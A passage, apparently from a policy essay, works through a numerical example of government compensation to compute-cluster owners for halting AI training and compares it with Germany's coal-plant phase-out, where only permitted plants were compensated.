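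The second approach can be tested on the cluster that earns 100 a year in inference. If the government covers the cost of leaving training and the owner would have to pay 100 to return, the owner leaves when training income falls below 70 and returns only when it rises above 162. If the owner had to pay 100 for each switch, it would leave only when training income fell below 59. The government's payment therefore makes the halt easier to start, and if the rules lapsed, an owner who could earn 140 from training would still not return.

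A promise of compensation could also encourage companies to buy more chips before a halt, since the government would bear part of the loss. Germany's law limited this problem by banning new coal plants, except those that already had permits. A government compensating chip owners could similarly pay only for equipment installed before it announced the scheme.
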